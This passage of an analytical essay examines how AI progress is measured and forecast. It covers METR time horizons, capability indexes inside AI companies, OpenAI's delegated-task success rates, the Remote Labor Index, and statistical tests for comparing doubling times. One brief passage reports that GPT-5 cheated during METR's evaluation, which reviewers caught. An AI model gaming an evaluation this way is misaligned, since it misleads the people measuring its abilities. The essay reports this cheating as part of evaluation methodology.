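
This calculation doesn't address the whole objection. It assumes that every benchmark's success curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts, and it cannot correct for changes in which skills the benchmarks test.

For METR's horizons, the suspected artefact comes from the join between single-step tasks and longer ones that may separate agents more sharply. Lewis places this join at an average score of about 25% on METR's suite. In the data Epoch AI published, GPT-3.5 averages 21% and GPT-4 averages 36%, so the record score had already passed the join in March 2023, which makes the join a less likely explanation for the change in 2024.

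Progress then sped up among models that were all past the join. The average score rose by 12 percentage points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. It rose by 27 points in the next 17 months, to Claude Opus 4.5, which is about twice as fast. The join may explain why progress looked slow before 2023, but it does not explain why progress sped up after June 2024.

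Another reply is that Epoch AI also found a speed-up in its mathematics index, but that index has the same weakness because most of its benchmarks date from 2024 or later. The steady trend on WeirdML is consistent with both accounts, because Lewis would also expect a steady trend from a single test whose slope cannot change partway through the series.

Refitting the index with only the benchmarks that existed before 2024 would help decide between them, although models have saturated many of those. For now, the index supports METR's result less than a fully independent measure would. There is still good evidence of some speed-up in 2024, because it appears within one part of METR's suite, but the index's 85% may not be a reliable estimate of its size.

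### Indexes inside AI companies

AI companies can calculate the same kind of index with benchmarks and models that outsiders never see. Anthropic's version, which it introduced in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, combines internal and external benchmarks, according to the methods note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

That version is the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the main estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

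| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The earlier period starts only a month before the bend that Epoch AI found, so the doubling would be a second speed-up on top of the one in 2024. Epoch AI's 15.5 points a year is for the best public models from any company, while the 1.9 is for one company's models, including unreleased ones, on a different index. Multiplying the two and converting the result into a doubling every two months would therefore be a mistake.

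METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Epoch AI's public scores suggest that the gap also exists partly because Anthropic was catching up. In early October 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5, a ratio of 1.7. The same calculation for the record across all developers gives a ratio of only 1.2. These ratios depend on a handful of models, but they show how a company's progress can speed up more than the frontier's.

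Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate further, from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz argues that the change could be attributed to a single jump at Mythos if only public models were considered, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot check the internal models' scores.

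Readers also cannot check most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The overall figure of about 2 therefore depends partly on METR's judgement of data that readers cannot see, and the published index alone is consistent with a wide range of values.

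The redactions matter even more for judging what caused the speed-up, which no index can identify. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether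 a company is just above or just below a doubling.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) lists the company's own version of the index, "OpenAI ECI", as one of three measures of research output, along with lines of code changed and experiments run. Code changes and experiments can increase without producing better models, so an index of the models themselves is a useful check on those counts. But OpenAI's points are interchangeable with Anthropic's only if both companies use the same benchmarks and anchors. It is safer to compare how much each company's pace has changed on its own index.

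METR now has its own index, called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November update, separate from their checks on the time horizon. If MCI, like Epoch AI's index, estimates task difficulty from models' results, it could keep ranking models on tasks that METR does not have the resources to time. Expressing that progress in hours would still require converting MCI scores to time horizons, with the same risks beyond the range where METR has measured both.

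## Checking benchmark trends against real work

Benchmarks and company indexes measure agents on tasks that researchers picked in advance. OpenAI has also measured how its agents do on tasks that its own researchers needed done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also reported figures for longer tasks.

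| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

### How OpenAI measured delegated work

OpenAI described its method in a September report. The tasks are whatever people in its research organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, asked coding agents to do. An AI classifier judged from each session whether the agent had succeeded. The human times are estimates, and nobody did the tasks by hand for comparison. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, so an analyst should not add the new figures to the September chart.

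Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overstates the agents' success rate, because clear outcomes are more common on work that is easy to check. If a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded on 20% of those, the October figure would be about 40% instead of 46%.

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate. This overstates how often agents failed, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent completed after a single hint. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour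 tasks.

The same distinction explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern works under human direction, so a system can meet OpenAI's standard with human help, which is not allowed for in the table's figures.

### What changing habits do to the trend

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not come entirely from better agents. Success rates differ by type of work, so a change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect. If one task in five were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half of all tasks, the same agents would have a 52% success rate. OpenAI reported a notable increase in monitoring between January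 and August, although other kinds of work grew too.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 40% on hard ones, while the share of delegated tasks that are easy falls from 90% to 50%. The overall success rate rises only from 55% to 60%. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this distortion, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

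People have become more ambitious in what they delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who sent it at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise may only mean that people sent more requests, since one long task is enough to count. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from just over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October, so the tasks behind the October success rate may be quite different from those in March.

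An experiment can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can pick an easier or harder one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's result after eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment was a pilot on a single optimisation task, a kind of work at which models were already strong, and hours saved by a person working with an agent cannot be converted into a time horizon.

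### The horizons implied by OpenAI's figures

The two time bands are just enough to sketch a success curve for each month. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and assuming METR's logistic formula, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

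The two doubling times differ so much because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

The 50% row is more reliable because October's success rates are close to 50%. The 80% row depends on extending the curve far beyond the two bands. If March's figure for the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have fallen slightly between March and October, while the doubling time at 50% would have changed only from 5 months to about 6.

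### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that figures like these contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam also uses data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and compares both companies' internal 80% horizons with horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index and the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario by members of the AI Futures group. The table shows how many times longer the projected horizons are than the internal ones.

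| Projected 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index, for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted from the index, for the best model of 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row corresponds to a projected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the sketch above.

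Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. How much the gap grows depends heavily on the success rate. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow 3.8-fold over the seven months from March to October. In the sketch, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold over that period, which would triple the gap, and its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, which would widen the gap by about half.

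### Testing it against the objections

Naam lists three objections to the comparison. One is that the index is unsuitable for it. Converting the index's scores to hours is unreliable, but a similar gap appears without any conversion. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours for the best public models in November. If their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, they are 4.5 to 7 hours, or roughly 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours in the sketch. The choice of index therefore does not explain most of the gap.

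Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. This objection applies to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model available anywhere with the companies' internal results, but not to the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched the models. If OpenAI's internal horizon is the same in both comparisons, using a stronger model accounts for a factor of about four.

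It is still unknown whether Anthropic's researchers see the same gap between benchmarks and their own work. Naam complains that the company has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's October assessment cannot settle the question for outsiders because of Anthropic's redactions.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in another team's system, or for an experiment that cannot work. Benchmarks have this problem too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If 30% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 70% of them, so the benchmark would have no 80% horizon, just as 2% of faulty tasks would rule out a 99% horizon.

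To show how much this matters, the table uses the sketch to recalculate OpenAI's 80% horizons. It assumes that a given share of tasks is impossible in both months and both time bands, and counts success only on the rest.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
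| 50% | 51 minutes | 4.5 hours | 2.9 months |

If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the October horizon becomes 2.7 times as long, which leaves most of the 33-fold gap unexplained. But the doubling time falls from 19 months to 6. The objection therefore weakens Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly much more than the claim that it is large.

The true share of impossible tasks is unknown. Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible, though the share may be higher for other work. OpenAI may also have already removed some impossible tasks when it left out uncertain outcomes.

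### Whose hours count

The two sides also estimate human time differently, which could explain even more of the gap. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, while a task that OpenAI lists at two hours may take two hours for a researcher who already knows the code. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's experiment on its own software, an internal horizon of 12 minutes would be 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale.

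If, for example, 20% of delegated tasks are impossible and OpenAI's human times are for insiders, who are five times as fast as newcomers, OpenAI's October horizon would be 44 minutes × 5, or about 3.7 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a projected horizon of about 6.6 hours for the same models, so the two horizons would differ by less than a factor of two.

Both assumptions are plausible, but neither has been tested at OpenAI. The classifier's time estimates may not reflect an insider's speed, and METR's experiment was small. OpenAI could test both by timing some of its researchers and some outside contractors as they do a random sample of the delegated tasks without AI.

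Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading benchmark horizons as hours of a company's own work, where agents working alone would fall well short of finishing most six-hour assignments. It is much weaker evidence that METR's growth rate is wrong, because differences in how long humans take mostly change the level of the horizon, and the internal growth rate depends on the success rate, the share of impossible tasks and what researchers choose to delegate.

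### Messier tasks

Real assignments also tend to be messier than benchmark tasks. Naam argues that this is because researchers favor tasks a machine can score. Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure messiness in 2025 by rating METR's longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether a mistake is hard to undo.

Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length. Each additional messiness feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a tidier half and a messier half, they found that success rates had risen at a similar pace in both.

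That result covers only a limited range of tasks. The average task had about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues judged that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Given the slope of GPT-5's success curve, a drop in success rate from 50% to 42% shortens the horizon by about a third. If every extra feature had the same effect on the odds of success, the horizon would be about tenfold shorter for a task with nine features than for an average METR task. This extrapolation is rough, but the result is close to the 12-fold gap at 50% success between METR's suite and OpenAI's delegated work.

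A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 doublings to make up, or about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. This delay stays constant only if agents improve as quickly on very messy work as they did on the mildly messy tasks METR tested.

### When people judge the work

Automatic scoring can count work as finished when a person would send it back. METR tested this in August 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of them good enough to use without changes. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that the solutions that passed would need 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time a person would need for the whole task, so the agent had still done useful work.

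In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code that agents had written. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. To account for maintainers also rejecting some human-written code, METR had them review human-written solutions that the projects had accepted.

A constant rejection rate would lower the trend and also cap the success rate agents could reach. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing solutions, an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time by their standard, so it would have no 80% horizon. The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to rise nearly ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considered this evidence only suggestive.

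Human review can catch cheating as well as poor quality. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation of the model. METR's horizon estimates correct for cheating that its reviewers find, but not for working code that a maintainer would reject.

### METR's judgment tasks

Some work has no tests to pass, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind that are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

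Models did much worse on these open-ended tasks than on coding and optimisation, where they usually matched or beat skilled people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

The results are much weaker evidence of how fast models are improving. If every model scores zero, the test cannot show whether newer models are getting closer to a useful design. A graded scale could show this progress. For example, METR's researchers could estimate how many hours of work each design would need before they would use it, and track that estimate across model generations.

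*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. One example is a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

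METR's findings are consistent with that view, since the models it tested were improving on tasks that are hard to score automatically. But a benchmark of arguments still needs agreed answers or ratings. Choosing a research direction is harder to test, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Todd's reply is persuasive against the claim that progress stops on tasks that can't be checked automatically, but it doesn't show that progress on those tasks is as fast as on others.

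### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides a trend for freelance work that relies on human judgment throughout. It collected 240 projects that professionals had been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, animations and simple games. Agents receive the same brief and files as the professional did. People then compare the results and count a project as a success if a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

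In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. It also reported about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the rise is large even without Fable 5.2.

The freelancers took a median of about eleven and a half hours per project, but the index does not use these times to calculate its score. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly 12.5 months, about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Converting this gain into a doubling time requires an assumption about how steeply success falls as projects get longer. The table shows the doubling times under three assumptions.

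| If each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by | Doublings in 12.5 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, as on METR's suite | 5.6 | 2.2 months |
| 4, a much steeper curve | 2.4 | 5.2 months |
| 1.08, as on the labour-market tasks of Mertens and colleagues | More than 40 | About nine days |

The last result is absurd, and the choice between the other two is arbitrary. Human time may not predict difficulty well across such varied work, since a two-hour animation can be harder for an agent than a 20-hour data project. An analyst should leave the index as a success rate.

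This success rate is well suited to comparing models on the same projects, or one year's best result with the next year's. Its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence against the claim that agents improve quickly only where a program checks the answer, because people judged the work and most of it was not software engineering.

Comparing these results directly with OpenAI's 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks would be misleading. Agents did slightly better on the freelance projects, although those usually took people longer. But OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, an AI classifier judged the results, and the people and models were different. Freelance projects also come with a complete brief, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or joining a team. So although the index covers a wider range of occupations than METR's suite, its projects share one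 of the main features that make benchmark tasks easier than a job.

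## Testing whether two trend claims disagree

Two doubling times can differ in as many ways as the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's internal success rates do. An analyst has to remove those differences before asking whether the trends conflict. A sensible order is:

1. Confirm that both claims measure the same quantity.
2. Match the period, the systems, the success rate and the rule for choosing systems.
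3. Check that the task lengths overlap, since a doubling may not mean the same for short and long tasks.
4. Check where the human times came from.
5. Refit both trends on the systems they share.
6. Put an interval on the difference between the two growth rates.

The early checks are quick and may end the comparison. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires, whereas METR's horizon is a length of human time. A 100-step task might take a person ten minutes or a week, so we can infer little about growth in one kind of horizon from growth in the other.

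Unmatched claims can also look more alike than they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) for ten successive record holders on WeirdML, using a language model's predictions of how long the tasks take humans. METR found a doubling time of 4.3 months on TH1.1 for models from 2023 onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's suite, so the levels differ, but the slopes seem to agree until each series is split in two.

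| Benchmark | Doubling time, earlier part | Doubling time, later part |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 3.8 months (GPT-4 to o1-preview) | 6.5 months (o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6) |
| METR's original suite | About 7 months (GPT-4 to o1) | About 4 months (o1 to Claude Opus 4.5) |

Growth slowed on WeirdML and sped up on the other benchmark, and the averages happen to match. The WeirdML slowdown is uncertain. If o1-preview's true value were at the bottom of its interval, the two doubling times would be 4.4 and 5.4 months. Epoch AI used WeirdML's scores instead of predicted hours and found steady progress, so some of the slowdown may come from the language model's time estimates.

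### Why overlapping intervals do not prove agreement

Suppose one study reports a doubling time of 6 months, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 8.5, and another reports 4 months, with an interval from 3.3 to 5.0. The intervals overlap, but chance alone would not easily explain the difference between the two trends.

The calculation is simplest in doublings per year, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months. The two rates are 2 and 3, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the difference is

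√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42

The 95% interval for the difference is 1 ± 1.96 × 0.42, or 0.17 to 1.83 doublings a year, which excludes zero.

Overlap is even less informative when both estimates use the same tasks. If a suite's long tasks happen to be unusually easy, both trends come out too steep, and most of that error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. For example, when METR switched testing software, o3's horizon on the same tasks had an interval of 49 to 171 minutes with the old software and 39 to 150 minutes with the new. These intervals largely overlap, but METR also ran a paired t-test, which compares scores task by task, and found that o3 did significantly better with the old software.

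When two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

METR's two suites show how much the last term matters. For models from 2023 onwards, the suites give doubling times of 165 and 131 days, or 2.21 and 2.79 doublings a year. METR's intervals imply standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.29 on these yearly rates.

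| Assumed correlation | 95% interval for the difference, in doublings a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 0.52 | 0.03 to 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The two non-zero correlations are rough guesses based on the overlap between the suites. If each trend were a simple average over tasks, the correlation would be the number of shared tasks divided by the geometric mean of the suite sizes, 155/√(170 × 228), or 0.79. Counting only the 102 shared tasks that METR left unedited gives 0.52. With either value, the new suite's trend is steeper by more than random variation in task choice would explain, but treating the published intervals as independent suggests no clear difference.

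A paired bootstrap avoids having to guess the correlation between the two growth-rate estimates. In each round, the analyst draws one random sample of task families, tasks and runs, uses it to estimate every system's horizon for both claims, fits both trends and records the difference between their growth rates. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of these differences gives a 95% interval for the difference in growth rates. If the two task suites overlap only partly, the analyst uses the same draw of shared tasks for both suites and samples the remaining tasks separately.

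When two trends include some of the same systems, one unusually strong release can steepen both, so the analyst should leave out or resample the same systems in each. With only five or six systems, leaving out one at a time is easier to interpret than a bootstrap.

Readers can't reconstruct a paired interval from METR's chart because METR bootstraps each model's horizon separately, but they can rerun the analysis using METR's published code and results for both suites.

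If the interval for the difference between two trends includes zero, that does not show that the trends agree. The analyst should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. For example, a gap of half a doubling a year would make one of two initially equal horizons 1.4 times as long as the other after a year. If that is the smallest difference that matters, the trends agree closely enough when the whole interval is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the interval includes zero but extends well beyond either limit, the data are too imprecise to tell whether the trends agree.

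### Seven months against 3.6 months

The best-known pair of claims passes the first check, since both are doubling times for the 50% horizon on mostly software tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimate seven months, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate 3.6 months. The estimates cover different periods, systems and tasks, but METR has published enough results to vary most of these one at a time.

| Series | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
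|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues: TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 1.76 |
| Add models up to November 2025 | 196 days | 1.86 |
| Start in 2023 | 165 days | 2.21 |
| Change the suite to TH1.1 | 131 days | 2.79 |
| Kinniment and colleagues: TH2 | About 110 days | 3.33 |

The total gap is 1.57 doublings a year. Changing the period closes 28% of it, and switching to the TH1.1 suite closes another 37%, leaving about a third.

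Those shares depend on the start date. With a start in 2024, TH1 alone gives a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, which matches the figure METR reported in November 2026. The exact match is partly luck, because the same start date gives 89 days on TH1.1, but TH1 already contained a recent trend about as fast as the one METR reported. The two headline figures therefore do not contradict each other, since seven months is the average doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 and 3.6 months is the recent one. They conflict only if both are used as estimates of the current pace.

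A paired test can also check whether the change from TH1 to TH1.1 steepened the trend. METR's comparison of old and new horizons lists values from both suites for six record holders. An analyst can take the base-2 logarithm of each model's new horizon divided by its old one, then fit a line to the six results against release date. The line's slope is the difference between the two growth rates, and anything that affects a model equally on both suites cancels out.

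The paired difference is 0.54 doublings a year, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.05. Fitting the two trends separately and treating their errors as independent gives a much wider interval, from −0.2 to 1.3. But leaving out the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell by 57%, reduces the paired difference to 0.39, and its interval then just includes zero. The evidence favours METR's conclusion that the new tasks have a slightly different trend, but much of that evidence comes from one old model.

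The remaining step, from TH1.1 to TH2, is the hardest to test. If the TH2 trend is about as uncertain as the TH1.1 trend and the two share no tasks, the difference of 0.54 doublings a year has an interval from about −0.3 to 1.4. That range includes both a slight slowdown and a speedup of more than one doubling a year.

Running the same models on both suites would narrow this range. The models would need horizons below 16 hours on TH1.1, where its estimates are still reliable, and enough successes on TH2 tasks to give a usable horizon there. Models from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 seem the best candidates.

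Such overlaps get harder to collect over time. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from TH1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old software before those two models became unavailable. A group that plans to replace its suite should test current models on the new tasks while those models are still available.

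### What errors do to a forecast

A forecast of when agents will reach a horizon T, starting from H₀ and doubling every d months, is

months = d × log₂(T/H₀)

If the starting horizon is too long by a factor k, the forecast date is too early by d × log₂ k months, no matter how distant the target is. The table applies this formula to the largest error in level that ErnestScribbler found, to a tenfold error, and to the smaller of Naam's two ratios between projected and internal horizons.

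| Horizon too long by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |

Faster growth makes errors in level less costly, because agents make up the missing doublings sooner.

The effect of an error in slope, by contrast, grows with the length of the forecast. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. A year later, the horizon would be about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months and about 90 hours if it doubled every 7. After two years, it would be about 2,700 hours or 290 hours, so the gap would widen from threefold to more than ninefold.

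The target determines which error matters more. The next table shows the time from November 2026 until agents reach task lengths of a working month and a working year.

| Target | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Same level, doubling every 7 months | Tenth of the level, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months | 34 months |

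A tenfold error in level delays the date more than the slower slope does for targets below about 310 hours, such as the working month, and less for longer targets, such as the working year. Whether benchmark horizons apply to the work in question therefore matters most when planning for the next year, while the slope matters most when forecasting the 2030s.

The quantity being measured may change at these lengths. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to break up than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the hour it takes to fix one failing test, but a team can divide a month-long software project. Teams almost always divide projects that take years of work. Most such projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

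If so, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. A colleague at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A forecast that switched to that measure partway would fail the first check in the procedure.

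### Two forecasts from early 2026

Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra was forecasting horizons on tasks like those in TH1.1, while METR's figure of 27 hours comes from a harder suite, so the closeness of the two numbers doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

Projecting the old horizons forward at 3.6 months per doubling gives a rough conversion between the suites. But this conversion can't be used to score the forecast, because it assumes the growth rate that the forecast was trying to predict.

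It is fairer to calculate how fast horizons would have had to grow after Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1 in February.

| Horizon at the end of 2026, on TH1.1 | Doubling time needed from February |
|---|---|
| 24 hours (January median) | 10.8 months |
| 40 hours (January 80th percentile) | 6.2 months |
| 100 hours (Cotra's revised guess in March) | 3.5 months |

We can't use TH2 to set the level of the horizon, but its doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the one in the last row and would put the year-end horizon at about 96 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, but even starting from the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, the horizon would reach about 42 hours by the end of the year. The January forecast was therefore very probably too low, and the March revision looks about right. This assumes that the two suites have similar doubling times, and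 the change from TH1 to TH1.1 gives some reason to doubt that.

The other forecast, in a LessWrong post from early 2026, was that growth would begin to slow that year and return fully to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Joining horizons from two different suites, TH1.1 and TH2, into one series makes the slowdown appear to have come early. The same faulty comparison makes both Cotra's first forecast and this one look accurate.

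TH2's own slope shows no slowdown, but a fitted slope is slow to reflect a change in the trend. Suppose horizons doubled every 3.5 months for 14 months and then every 7 months for the next six. They would have doubled 4.9 times in 20 months, or once every 4.1 months on average, so the slowdown would hardly show. The evidence is against a large slowdown through most of 2026, but a small or very recent one remains possible.

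The 2027 part of the forecast is still unresolved. If two horizons start equal and one doubles every 3.6 months while the other doubles every 7, the first will be twice as long as the second after about seven and a half months. A different sample of tasks can often change a single model's horizon by that much, so data from the first half of 2027 probably won't show which rate is right unless METR compares models on the same tasks. If METR replaces TH2 before then, the comparison will again depend on models tested on both suites.

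Both forecasters could have avoided some of this trouble by naming the suite and stating what should happen if METR replaced it. A forecast of relative growth, such as "the record will rise at least fourfold on whichever suite METR uses at both dates", could still be checked if METR changed suites, as long as it retested an older record holder on the new one.

### What a trend claim should report

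A doubling time is much easier to compare with others if its authors also publish:

- the version of the task suite, the kinds of work it covers and the range of task lengths
- every system in the fit, with its date, its horizon and the rule for including it
- the success rate, and the trend at a second success rate if possible
- doubling times for two or three start dates
- how many human times come from timed attempts, separately for short and long tasks
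- the scaffold, the token limit, the pass marks and the treatment of runs in which the agent cheated
- an interval for the slope, with a note of what the authors resampled and what they held fixed
- results for each task and run, so that others can do a paired test
- results for several systems on both the old and new suites whenever the tasks change.

METR already publishes much of this, but many other benchmarks lack human completion times. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks, and only GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, gave a clear human time for each level of difficulty. The SWE-Bench Pro paper said only that its tasks take "hours to days". The original papers on SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld reported no human times, so estimating a time horizon from those benchmarks requires getting the times elsewhere.

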